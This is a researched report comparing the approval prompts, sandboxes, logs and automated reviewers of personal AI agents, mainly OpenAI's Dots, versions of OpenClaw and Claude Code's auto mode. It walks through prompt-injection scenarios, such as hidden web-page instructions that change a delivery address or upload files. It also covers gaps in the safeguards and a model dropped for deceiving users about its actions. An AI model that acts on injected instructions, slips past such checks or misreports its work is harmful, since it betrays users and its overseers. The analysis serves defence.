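*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises an early test by Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer. Newton's dot declined a radio show's request that clashed with the calendar, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped with an insurance broker's form by finding the lease, looking things up on city websites and checking budget documents. Newton was impressed. To do these ordinary office jobs, the agent needed access to Newton's messages, calendar and financial files.

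On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, and extended them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, they are also on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. Some employees may therefore have a dot available without their employer having decided whether to allow it, although a dot can't do much with accounts until it has access to them.

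The December announcement also shows how much a dot may do without being asked. It might notice that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal, or see that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and check the shop's price-match policy. In the television example, the dot starts the refund request only "once you approve".

### The possible link with OpenClaw

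When Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, Altman expected his work on personal agents to become core to the company's products. Dots are personal agents that, like OpenClaw, keep working in the background, act through the user's accounts and take on almost any errand. OpenAI also runs OpenClaw internally, so its engineers know the software well.

None of this shows that Dots contain OpenClaw's code or that Steinberger chose their defaults. Many companies were building personal agents in 2026, and OpenAI had sold two of its own before it hired him. The safest reading is that the defaults in Dots reflect what OpenAI chose for its own customers, regardless of who at the company made the decision.

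### When a dot asks first

The security news site Xcelcor checked Dots' controls against OpenAI's help pages on 3 December but did not try them on an account. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) is thus evidence of the documented defaults, which could differ from the effective ones. It describes these limits:

| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Opening a new website | The dot asks first if website access is set to "Always ask" |
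| Signing in with a saved login | The user checks the site's address and approves the login |
| Making a payment or a booking | OpenAI designed the dot to ask first |
| Changing a password or transferring money | The user has to take over and do it |

"Always ask" seems to be the initial setting, since Xcelcor tells readers to "keep" it. OpenAI advises against the loosest choice, "Always allow". The other limits in the table appear to be built into the product, unlike OpenClaw's prompts for commands, which users have to find in the settings and turn on.

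Purchases may involve more than one check. ChatGPT Wallet stores a user's payment card, and its help page covers how to "review and approve purchases", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help index.

The table doesn't include sending email or deleting files, although both can be impossible to undo. Another control may cover them, but users can't be sure that a dot will always ask before doing either.

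Dots have at least two other controls. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) has a section on Custom Rules, which let users set preferences for what a dot may do, and another on "a separate check before dots act". The check may resemble Auto-review in Codex, where a second agent judges requests to leave the sandbox. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for longer tasks, similarly combines confirmation policies with automated review of potentially unsafe actions.

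This kind of review is harder when an agent starts work unprompted. Codex's reviewer considers what the user wanted, and a programmer's latest request is good evidence of that. When a dot spots a cheaper television on its own, a reviewer has no request to compare the dot's plan with. Standing rules could partly replace the request. For example, if a user has told the dot to decline any invitation that clashes with the calendar, a reviewer that sees this rule can treat a refusal of a radio station's invitation as authorised.

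### What a newly connected account allows

A dot can reach an account through a connected app or by signing in to a website with its cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers. Signing in became much easier on 2 December, when OpenAI let dots use logins saved in ChatGPT's password manager, in 1Password or on the user's phone.

Users can pick and approve a login in 1Password, and OpenAI states that the model never sees the password. Users can also type a password into a form that sends it straight to the browser. These methods should prevent a malicious page from tricking the model into revealing the password. They don't cover passwords that someone pastes into the chat or leaves in a document.

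However, hiding the password does not limit what the dot can do with the account. Once signed in, the dot stays signed in until the website ends the session or the user clears the browser's cookies. By approving one login, the user may be giving it days of access, including for tasks nobody had thought of at the time. A dot allowed to check one parcel's delivery date could also see old orders and saved addresses.

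Connected apps depend on the permissions the user grants and on the rules of the connected service. OpenAI's clearest statement of a default concerns a different product, the workspace agents that organisations build for their staff. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, these agents need a person's approval by default for actions that can change something, but the agent's builder can alter this. The agents can use any data their connected tools make available.

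If Dots follow the same pattern, a dot could read a newly connected mailbox immediately but would have to ask before sending any mail. That would be a sensible default, though reading the mail would still expose the dot to prompt injection.

### Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released Operator, its first agent for consumers, in January 2025. Operator used a browser in the cloud to fill in forms and place orders. OpenAI said the model behind it handled most steps automatically but required the user to confirm sensitive ones, such as entering login details or answering a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs.

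Operator also needed supervision because it often failed to complete tasks. Its model completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of using a computer, compared with 72.4% for people. On WebArena, a test of using websites, it scored 58.1%, compared with 78.2% for people. A person watching it could catch ordinary mistakes as well as dangerous actions.

ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025. According to VentureBeat, it built on Operator and could also connect to apps such as Gmail and GitHub. To give it access to a website, the user signed in through a special browser view. It could also run commands in a terminal. Most of its tasks took five to thirty minutes.

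OpenAI trained this agent to ask before any destructive or irreversible action, according to an article archived by News Sniffer. The rule also covered actions with "real-world consequences", such as purchases. PC Gamer's writer reasonably wondered how narrowly OpenAI defined that phrase. It might not cover a tactless reply to a friend, for example, although that could matter more to the user than a small purchase.

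Neither Operator nor its successor, ChatGPT agent, lasted long. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT* reported that Operator would close within weeks of ChatGPT agent's launch. ChatGPT agent has since closed too, and its help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, now directs users to ChatGPT Work and the cloud browser. Dots also use the cloud browser, so their browsing, at least, is more clearly connected to OpenAI's earlier agents than to OpenClaw.

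OpenAI has kept the confirmations for signing in and for purchases through these changes, though signing in now takes less effort. Operator's users confirmed the entry of their login details, ChatGPT agent's users signed in themselves, and a dot's user can approve the use of a saved login. Users have to make money transfers and change passwords themselves.

It is less clear whether OpenAI kept the rule on destructive actions for Dots. ChatGPT agent was supposed to ask before all of them, which would include deleting a folder of email. The limits Xcelcor lists for Dots are more specific and do not mention deletion. OpenAI may have kept the old rule in the model's training, or it may have let the separate check make some of these decisions. Letting the check decide would mean fewer interruptions, but a user might learn of a deletion only afterwards.

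Confirmations also differ in whether the model can skip them. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation because OpenAI had trained the model to ask, and a model can be tricked into not asking. When a user approves a login in 1Password, the approval happens outside the model, so a malicious web page cannot trick the model into skipping it. OpenAI says a dot is designed to ask before payments, which could mean either kind of protection.

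### The limits of a cloud computer

A dot starts on a separate cloud computer that has none of the user's own files, so a bad command there can damage only what is on that machine, not the user's downloads folder. OpenAI also gives each dot its own workspace. Users need no technical knowledge to get this isolation and have no obvious reason to switch it off, since it never interrupts them.

It does much less for connected accounts. Suppose that a user lets a dot sign in to an online shop on Monday to track a parcel, and on Thursday the dot reads a web page that contains a hidden instruction to change the shop's delivery address. Several protections might apply:

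1. The website prompt doesn't appear, because the shop is no longer a new site.
2. The sign-in prompt doesn't appear either if Monday's session is still open.
3. The payment prompt doesn't appear, because changing an address costs nothing.
4. The model may recognise the instruction as malicious, or the separate check may stop the change.

The user sees no prompt until the dot next tries to buy something, and by then the address on the order may be wrong, even though the cloud computer has worked as intended. A malicious instruction in an email could cause a similar problem in a connected mailbox.

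In a help page quoted by Xcelcor, OpenAI acknowledges that its defences against hidden instructions reduce this risk "but they do not eliminate it". OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT agent, which ran on its servers too, brought new risks because it could "work directly with your data", according to *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy and security?* by the campaign group Privacy International.

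A user can pause a dot by choosing "Pause" in its profile, which is easier than stopping an agent on a computer in another room. Summer Yue had to run to the machine to stop an OpenClaw agent from deleting email. But a dot may be working while its user is asleep and can't pause it. ChatGPT agent's half-hour tasks were easier for a person to supervise.

### What users can see afterwards

Since 2 December, Dots have had an Activity view that lists what a dot is doing and what it has done. Selecting a task shows each step. The view is much easier to use than OpenClaw's transcripts and audit history, which an owner has to know about and understand. Xcelcor recommends checking the view once a week but does not state how long OpenAI keeps the entries, so anyone who may need proof of a transaction months later should save their own copy.

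A record of steps is particularly useful when an agent's own account is unreliable. The day before the launch, OpenAI announced that it had abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model than the one in Dots, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. A user who can see the steps doesn't have to rely on the agent's account, as long as the harness produces the list and the model doesn't.

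Users have less control over what a dot remembers. A dot shares memories with ChatGPT, and OpenAI states that users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories". Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing but does not erase what the dot already remembers. This could be a security problem as well as a privacy one. If a malicious page got a false statement into a dot's memory, such as a new bank account number for the user's landlord, the user could not find and remove that entry.

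OpenAI may also use a dot's work for training. On personal plans, the "Improve the model for everyone" setting covers the dot's actions and data from connected apps, and users can turn it off. Someone who accepted this setting years ago for ordinary chats might not realise that it now also covers the contents of a connected mailbox.

### Muse and the other competitors

TechSpot and other outlets presented Dots as OpenAI's answer to Muse, Meta's consumer agent, which had a head start. Newton reported that Mark Zuckerberg had heavily promoted Muse the week before Dots came out, presenting it as a new product on par with Instagram and WhatsApp.

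Smaller companies were competing as well. Town lets people delegate work by messaging an AI character, and Instinct offers a personal agent that people also message. People can use OpenClaw through messages too.

Muse is free, and Meta plans to fund it by taking a share of the transactions it carries out. This gives Meta a financial reason to make purchases quick, since users might reconsider at each approval prompt and Meta earns nothing from an abandoned purchase. A monthly subscription does not create the same incentive against careful confirmation. The incentive does not show that Muse buys things without asking, and unwanted purchases would soon lead to refunds and lost customers.

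OpenAI may face the same pressure later. Altman told reporters at the launch to expect a mass-market product for billions of people someday. If that product is free, OpenAI will have to pay for it somehow, and many users will never open a settings page, so they will keep whatever defaults OpenAI chooses.

### Objections and OpenAI's answers

OpenAI asked customers to give Dots access to their email and bank details after publishing a series of reports about agents that misbehaved in testing. Altman and other executives responded to concerns about trust by saying that Dots would use GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better aligned than the model it had abandoned.

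In one of OpenAI's evaluations, GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and about 75% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These figures are relative, so they do not show how often Astra still does something unintended. In the same evaluation, additional confirmation and automated review improved the results further, even for Astra. The results are a reason to trust a dot more when it runs on a better model, but also a reason to keep the prompts.

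Privacy campaigners raise a different objection, which better model behaviour would not resolve. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, argued in 2025 that agents threaten privacy by connecting services that used to be separate. PC Gamer quoted her as saying that to arrange an evening out, an agent has to "text your friends, pull the data out of your texts". Privacy International asked what happens to the data of a user's family and employer when an agent reads it.

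OpenAI responds to such concerns mainly by letting subscribers choose which accounts to connect, which websites a dot may open and whether its work trains future models. Newton's bookkeeper, whose questions a dot answered, had none of these controls because only the subscriber gets them.

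## Versions of OpenClaw packaged by other companies

Dots may share little with OpenClaw except their purpose, but several other companies offer OpenClaw itself under a new name. They all start from the same code, so differences in their defaults show how much of OpenClaw's permissiveness is a choice. NVIDIA puts the agent in a sandbox and blocks its access to most of the internet. Tencent runs it on the user's own computer, as OpenClaw does, but asks before giving it access to files, email or the command line. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, will run it on its own servers, which keeps the agent away from the user's files but means the company keeps the records.

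### NVIDIA's sandbox around OpenClaw

NVIDIA released NemoClaw as an early preview on 16 March 2026. NVIDIA says on GitHub that its installer creates a new copy of OpenClaw inside a sandbox. A separate program, OpenShell, runs the sandbox and enforces its limits from outside. OpenClaw's own settings matter less because OpenShell limits which files and websites commands can reach, even if OpenClaw may run every command without a prompt.

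The agent can write to its home folder, `/sandbox`, and to a folder for temporary files. It can read but not change the folders that hold system programs and settings, according to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*. The owner's downloads folder is in neither group, so an agent asked to tidy it would find no files there until the owner made them available.

These file rules rely on Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel since version 5.13. On an older kernel, the sandbox starts without them and gives no warning, according to NVIDIA's *Review Sandbox Hardening*. The container and ordinary file ownership still give some protection, but the same version of NemoClaw can have different effective defaults depending on the computer's kernel.

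NVIDIA's marketing makes the file rules sound stricter than they are. A promotional page that NVIDIA (2026) updated in June describes the agent's home folder as read-only and its OpenClaw settings as unchangeable. NVIDIA's May documentation, *NemoClaw Security Best Practices*, says both are writable by default so that the agent can install skills and manage its own settings. It warns that an agent could use this access to redirect its model requests to an attacker's server, although OpenShell would still have to permit the connection. The home folder was still writable in December, which NVIDIA calls intentional.

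The agent runs under a user account without administrator rights. It can start at most 512 processes, so a runaway program can't overwhelm the computer. NVIDIA also removed compilers and the networking tool netcat, because an attacker could use them to build malicious software or get around the web filter. However, the standard installation weakens this protection by letting the agent download software packages, which can include similar tools.

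One of the documented process protections may seldom have worked. On a page from May, NVIDIA described OpenClaw's gateway as running under a different account from the agent, so that a compromised agent could not stop the gateway and restart it with altered settings. On the same page, NVIDIA noted that this separation failed when OpenShell prevented programs from gaining new privileges, which OpenShell did automatically. By December, NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* listed as a known limitation that the gateway and the agent shared an account.

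### What "deny by default" leaves open

OpenShell blocks every outside connection that its rules do not list. Most rules name both a destination and the programs that may contact it. For example, only OpenClaw can access the OpenClaw documentation site, and its access is read-only. OpenShell also checks a fingerprint of each program, so an agent cannot get through by replacing an approved program with another of the same name.

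The baseline list is short. It covers NVIDIA's model service, OpenClaw's own sites, the skill library ClawHub and a registry of JavaScript software. But during installation the owner also picks one of four tiers, and the default tier goes beyond the baseline:

| Tier | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|
| Restricted | The baseline, plus any search or chat service the owner has selected |
| Balanced (default) | Also several sources of software packages and AI models |
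| Open | Also chat apps, Outlook, the work tracker Jira and other services |
| Personal | Almost any address, through the two ports that web traffic normally uses |

Home users may pick the Personal tier because of its name, without realising that it is the loosest. OpenShell does not inspect what the agent sends through those two ports, and it does not ask the owner for approval. If a malicious PDF contained instructions to upload a tax return from the agent's workspace to an unfamiliar address, the Balanced tier would block the upload, but the Personal tier would allow it. NVIDIA recommends Personal only for trusted prompts and data. To leave this tier, the owner has to create a new sandbox.

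NVIDIA has both tightened and loosened its network defaults. In an early edition of NVIDIA's *Network Policies*, the baseline included GitHub, Telegram and Anthropic's servers, and any program in the sandbox could use the Telegram connection. A compromised agent could have used that connection to send files to an attacker's bot. By December the baseline no longer included these services. The May list of options does not include the Personal tier's open access to the web, so NVIDIA seems to have added it later.

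### How a NemoClaw owner grants more access

When the agent tries to reach an unlisted address, OpenShell blocks the connection and logs the attempt. The owner can run `openshell term` to see the address and the program that tried to contact it, then approve or deny the request. If nobody is watching, the connection stays blocked. In May, OpenClaw itself still let commands run by default when nobody was there to approve them.

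An approval survives restarts and ends only when the owner destroys the sandbox and creates another, according to the security page of NVIDIA's documentation. Someone who approves a large file-hosting site for one download may therefore leave it accessible for months. A less detailed page of the documentation describes the approval as lasting for the session.

These prompts cover connections but not commands, so if the owner copies a folder into the sandbox, the agent can delete everything in it without triggering OpenShell's approval screen. The prompts also don't cover what the agent does inside a permitted service. If the owner turns on the Outlook option, the agent gets access to email, and OpenShell cannot check whether the owner wanted a particular message sent.

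NemoClaw also keeps the keys for its main model services outside the sandbox, where the agent can't reach them, unlike secrets in OpenClaw's own store. The agent sees a placeholder, and OpenShell substitutes the real key as the request leaves the sandbox.

### NemoClaw's logs and NVIDIA's telemetry

OpenShell records each connection it allows or refuses, including the program, the destination and usually the reason for a refusal. It also records process starts and policy changes. NVIDIA's *Observability Overview* lists one-line summaries as always on and full structured records as optional. NemoClaw tries to turn on the fuller audit logging in some situations, and since version 0.0.135 it has shown a notice when it does, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*.

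The logs are outside the part of the sandbox where the agent works, so they should be much harder for a compromised agent to alter than OpenClaw's transcripts. But NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging* gives a limit of three daily files of each type, and under Docker the files are in temporary memory and disappear with the sandbox. An owner who discovers a problem two weeks later will probably have no logs to consult unless they arranged to copy them elsewhere.

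On a promotional page about OpenShell, NVIDIA advertises "no external telemetry" and says all log data stays on the customer's own machines. The claim about logs fits the documentation, because owners have to turn on any export of security logs. But the telemetry claim conflicts with NVIDIA's technical documentation, which refers to anonymous usage data that OpenShell collects.

Since version 0.0.136, NemoClaw's installer and many of its commands have tried by default to send NVIDIA an anonymous record of each completed operation, including choices of model and policy. Owners can turn this off. OpenClaw's own usage statistics are off until the owner turns them on, so NVIDIA's version is looser than the original on this one setting.

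### Tencent's QClaw

Tencent, which owns the Chinese messaging service WeChat, contributes to OpenClaw and repackages it as QClaw. According to OpenClaw, Tencent's full-time maintainers work on OpenClaw's security and stability and on ClawHub, and Tencent's security team shares vulnerability reports with the project.

Tencent launched an international test version of QClaw on 21 April for people without the technical knowledge to set up OpenClaw (Tencent, 2026). They download an app for Windows or macOS, register and scan a QR code, and can have the agent running on their own computer within three minutes. They can then direct it from a phone.

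QClaw asks for permissions one at a time. Tencent's *What QClaw Can Do on Your Computer* lists them, including files, the command line, email, the browser and screen recording, with the camera, microphone and location as optional. Users can withdraw any permission later, but once they choose "allow", QClaw acts within that permission without asking each time. Tencent warns that users cannot recover deleted files or sent emails.

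On the day QClaw launched, a new OpenClaw installation let the agent run commands without asking the user. QClaw's default is somewhat stricter, because users decide on each addition to the agent's access, and someone who never needs it to read email never has to allow that. Once the user has permitted a job, though, there may be little difference. An agent with access to files can delete forty installers from the downloads folder after a single "allow", perhaps given weeks earlier for another task. The permissions also overlap, since an agent allowed to use the command line can delete a file as easily with a command as with the file tool.

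Tencent also has a check for risky actions, but describes it inconsistently. On the safety page, Tencent mentions malicious instructions and attempts to exploit vulnerabilities. *Understanding the Risks*, another version of the page, instead lists file deletion, messages and payments, and there Tencent calls the check "not foolproof". In both versions, Tencent says the check flags actions, which could mean that it prompts the user or only adds a note to the history.

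Tencent's blog post *QClaw Security Gateway* describes far stricter defaults than OpenClaw's. It says QClaw gives each action a risk score out of 100, requires approval for scores above 60 and blocks actions that score above 80. It also says QClaw cannot write files, delete files or send email by default. But the safety page contains no risk scores and treats reading and sending email as one permission. The safety page is the better guide to what users get, because Tencent also uses it to tell them that they are responsible for everything QClaw does.

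It is also unclear whether QClaw runs in a sandbox. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as running inside one taken from Tencent's PC security software. The international safety page says only that QClaw runs locally, and advises users to create a dedicated folder for the agent and keep backups. The Chinese and international editions may differ.

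Tencent has chosen a narrower default for WorkBuddy, its closed-source agent. In an interview with KrASIA, *Tencent gets bolder with agentic AI as OpenClaw sparks hype and competition*, Ding Ning of Tencent said that WorkBuddy works only in folders that the user names. If a user asks it to tidy the downloads folder, it should have no access to family photographs in the next folder.

### What Tencent can see

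QClaw logs every action, and users can read the full history, which is easier than piecing events together from OpenClaw's files. Tencent does not specify on its safety page where it keeps this history. It says that some of the agent's inputs and outputs may stay temporarily on its servers, but that it does not keep users' local files permanently.

Wang and colleagues report that requests from WeChat also pass through a Tencent server before reaching the QClaw app on the user's computer and then OpenClaw's gateway. Tencent's *QClaw Privacy Policy* (2026) names Tencent Cloud International as the data controller, the party legally responsible for how the service uses personal information. Someone who installs OpenClaw directly may also send text to a chat company and a model company, but no third company runs the agent service between them.

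The same Tencent company is the data controller for ClawPro, a cloud-based agent, according to Tencent Cloud's privacy policy (2026, updated in July). So running an agent locally does not by itself prevent the company from handling the user's data.

### Moonshot's hosted Kimi Claw

Moonshot runs the whole agent on its own servers. Subscribers on an expensive enough plan sign in, click "Create" and wait a few minutes. They then choose a name and persona for the agent and connect chat services such as Telegram, according to Moonshot AI's *Product overview*. During this setup, users are not asked what the agent may do without approval. If Moonshot has kept OpenClaw's default for commands, the agent runs them without asking for approval, but on a rented machine that has none of the user's own files.

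Moonshot AI's comparison page, *Kimi Claw*, advertises 40 GB of cloud storage and an agent that stays online when the user's computer is off. Anything the user uploads to the agent and the session transcripts OpenClaw saves are therefore on Moonshot's servers. The owner of a home installation could copy or delete those files, but a Kimi Claw subscriber depends on Moonshot for both, and on its rules about which employees can read them.

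Moonshot AI's *Deploy OpenClaw in seconds* also offers to install the agent on the user's own computer instead of a separate machine, which lets it manage local files, or to link an OpenClaw that is already there. Wang and colleagues found that the linking software gives Kimi's website a terminal on the computer and includes a tool that uploads local files to Moonshot. The software also keeps its own logs, which leave out large files but may contain fragments of content. Linking an existing installation could therefore leave the risk to local files in place and add another way for data to leave the computer.

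Kimi's website has one filter that OpenClaw lacks. It blocks messages that contain certain sensitive terms, such as the path to a system's list of user accounts. This stops crude attacks typed into the site, but a rephrased request could get past it. Because the filter checks the user's messages, it may not catch an instruction hidden in a web page that the agent opens later.

Other Chinese companies also offer either local or hosted versions. Zhipu AI's AutoClaw installs on the user's computer, while MiniMax's MaxClaw and Volcano Engine's ArkClaw run in the cloud. Customers who instead rent a server and install OpenClaw on it keep OpenClaw's settings and have to secure them themselves. Alibaba Cloud's *Your OpenClaw might be compromised! Secure it now* warns that configuration mistakes or malicious plugins could let an attacker take over the entire server.

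### Security tests of the packaged versions

Wang and colleagues tested OpenClaw and five Chinese versions of it with 205 harmful tasks, such as collecting passwords or spreading to other computers on a network. All six systems carried out some of them. Tasks that gathered information about the system, such as listing files or checking network connections, succeeded most often because ordinary maintenance uses the same commands.

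In the overall results, QClaw failed far more often than OpenClaw, and MaxClaw failed slightly less often than OpenClaw. These results are weak evidence about their defaults, because the researchers ran the systems with different models. For instance, QClaw used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenClaw used GPT-5.4 mini.

One comparison used the same model, Kimi K2.5, on both OpenClaw and Kimi Claw. Attempts to spread to other computers succeeded in 8% of tests on OpenClaw and 67% on Kimi Claw. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the software around the model, including more permissive settings. That is plausible, but each category contained only about 16 tests on average, and Kimi Claw's machine may have had more of the necessary tools installed. Still, the result at least gives reason not to assume that a company's version is safer than the original.

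### Safer defaults and easy installation

| | OpenClaw, late April to November 2026 | NemoClaw, Balanced tier, December 2026 | QClaw, international version | Kimi Claw, hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where commands run | The owner's computer | A sandbox that the owner runs | The user's computer | Moonshot's servers |
| Files within reach | Any that the owner's account can open | Those in the sandbox | Those the user permits | Those on the hosted machine |
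| What needs approval | No commands | Connections to unlisted addresses | Each type of access, once | Setup includes no choice of approvals |
| Where the records are | The owner's computer | The owner's machines, for a few days | Users can read a history; some data may be on Tencent's servers | Moonshot's servers |

NemoClaw, NVIDIA's version of OpenClaw, has had a sandbox on by default since March, which is the clearest evidence that OpenClaw's lack of one is a choice. NemoClaw was already adding several safeguards automatically when IMDA advised OpenClaw users in May to be ready to add their own.

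The sandbox makes installation harder. NemoClaw needs Docker or similar software, and on Windows also a Linux environment. On a Mac, the owner has to install Apple's developer tools and start the container software before running the installer. People who can do all this are likely to understand a prompt about a network address. For people who can't, Tencent promises to have QClaw running in three minutes. That promise would be difficult to keep if they had to install extra software.

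Moonshot hosts the agent, so its customers get a separate machine without installing anything. In return, they pay for a subscription and give up control over their records. A home user who wants both an isolated agent and logs on their own computer still has to do the technical work.

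## Claude Code and the pressure to ask users less often

Anthropic built the coding agent Claude Code itself, so its defaults did not come from a hobby project. When Claude Code came out in early 2025, it asked users before changing a file or running a command. Since August 2026, a second model has decided whether to allow most of these actions, instead of the user. In Anthropic's tests, this model stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, but independent researchers found that it often fails when a request is vague about what the agent may act on.

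### From asking every time to automatic review

Claude Code's original default was that "every file write and bash command asks for approval", according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced automatic review in March 2026. Anthropic considered this default safe, but users could not start a large task and walk away.

Users who tired of the prompts could turn on a sandbox, which needed more configuration for each new capability. They could also start the program with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which removed the prompts without adding another safeguard. Anthropic recommended this mode only for isolated environments. Anthropic reported that by the summer of 2026, 25% of interactive sessions were starting in it.

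Auto mode was meant as a middle way. It began as an option for customers on the Team plan and became the default in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Where auto mode applied |
|---|---|
| March | Claude Code on the Team plan, if the user turned it on |
| 14 August | New Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Late October | New sessions in most of Anthropic's other Claude apps on those plans |
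| By 12 November | Interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan |

Anthropic announced the August change in the week of 3 to 7 August, a week before it took effect. According to *Week 32* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for that week, people who had already chosen a default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch. Defaults that companies had set for their staff also stayed in place. Large organisations and developers who pay for Claude by usage had longer to prepare. The November date for every plan comes from *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), whose account was checked against that month's version.

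Some sessions still start in the old mode, which Anthropic now calls Manual. They include sessions at organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law, and automated runs that nobody is watching. In an automated run, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has allowed it in advance.

Anthropic changed the default for confirmation but not for isolation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares six coding agents and lists Claude Code's sandbox as something users have to turn on. A command that the reviewer approves therefore normally runs on the user's own computer.

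### How auto mode decides

Claude Code puts each action through a series of checks, which Claude Code's documentation describes in order:

1. The user's own rules come first. A rule can refuse an action, force a prompt or allow something specific, such as one test command. Auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as one for all Python scripts, because a script can do almost anything.
2. Reading files and editing those in the working folder need no review. Sensitive files, such as Git's records and Claude Code's own settings, are an exception. Claude Code also asks the user the first time it wants to read a file outside the folder.
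3. If a command would delete something critical, such as the whole home folder, a prompt appears in the terminal for two minutes. Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers.
4. The reviewing model judges nearly everything else, including most commands, web requests and uses of connected services.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, most of the agent's earlier actions and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. It also leaves out the contents of files and web pages, which can contain prompt injections. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that, without this material, the reviewer cannot tell whether an agent cancelling a job by its number looked the number up or invented it.

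The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the action again and writes out its reasoning, which removes most of the false alarms. A separate detector scans incoming web pages and files for hidden instructions and warns the agent about any it finds.

By default the reviewer blocks sending private data elsewhere, changing live systems, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. If a user starts Claude Code in the downloads folder and asks it to tidy up, the reviewer would probably block the deletion of an old installer, because Anthropic's instructions are that a vague request such as "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them. OpenClaw's defaults and Codex's Auto setting would both allow the deletion.

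When Claude Code blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, normally without prompting the user. The agent then looks for a safer method or asks the user. The user can also approve the action from a list of recent blocks. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

Users can approve a blocked action in the chat, but they have to be specific. To let the agent overwrite a project's shared history, for example, the user has to name the branch; "You can force-push" is not enough. The reviewer is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. For those, the user would have to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

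The reviewer also enforces limits that users type into the chat, such as "don't push". It finds these limits by rereading the conversation each time, so compaction can remove them, as it removed Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must not happen.

### Approval rates and error rates

Anthropic reported in the spring that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. These rates could mean that people had stopped reading the prompts, or that most of the requests were harmless. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This suggests that they think harder about plans, although a plan may just give them more to disagree with.

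A controlled experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command they were shown. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Adding human review to auto mode would have helped little, because the testers stopped only six commands that auto mode allowed.

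The testers had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than people using Claude Code on their own projects. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Even so, those users would have to be about six times as attentive as the testers to match the reviewer on these commands.

Anthropic had published error rates for the reviewer when it introduced auto mode:

| What Anthropic tested | Number of actions | Reviewer's error |
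|---|---|---|
| Real actions from its employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real actions that went beyond what an employee wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send private data out | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday mistakes but also the least certain. It represents about nine missed actions in a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, asking the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise a force-push.

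Anthropic has since given the reviewer a newer model and more information. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the reviewer with artificial examples for two weeks, and the share of examples the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic's improvements. Apollo designed the examples to find weaknesses, so these rates do not apply to ordinary work.

### A day with two harmful actions

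Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions in a day, 2 harmful and 198 harmless. A person approves 97% of the actions regardless of content, while the reviewer makes errors at Anthropic's published rates of 17% on harmful actions and 0.4% on harmless ones.

The person allows 2 × 0.97 = 1.94 harmful actions and blocks 198 × 0.03 = 5.94 harmless ones. The reviewer allows 2 × 0.17 = 0.34 harmful actions and blocks 198 × 0.004 = 0.79 harmless ones.

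| Who decides | Harmful actions allowed per day | Harmless actions blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| A person who approves 97% regardless of content | 1.94 | 5.94 |
| A person who approves 93% regardless of content | 1.86 | 13.86 |
| A person who catches 13.6% of harmful actions, as the testers did | 1.73 | Unknown |
| The reviewer, at Anthropic's published rates | 0.34 | 0.79 |

Over 30 days, the agent would propose 60 harmful actions. The person who approves 97% would allow about 58 of them, and the reviewer about 10. Asking the person would also cause more interruptions.

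The result depends on several assumptions:

- The person or the reviewer judges all 200 actions. In practice, Claude Code lets many through without asking either.
- The person pays no attention to content. The testers did somewhat better than that.
- The harmful actions resemble the 52 in Anthropic's sample.
- A blocked action stays blocked, and the agent doesn't get the same result another way.
- All harmful actions are equally bad. In reality, one deleted database could matter more than fifty smaller mistakes.

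The figure of two harmful actions a day is illustrative, not measured. A different figure would not change which of the two misses a larger share of harmful actions.

An attentive person would do better than the reviewer if they caught more than 83% of harmful actions, the reviewer's published rate. Anthropic acknowledged this in the spring, when it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action.

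### Evidence that people stop reading

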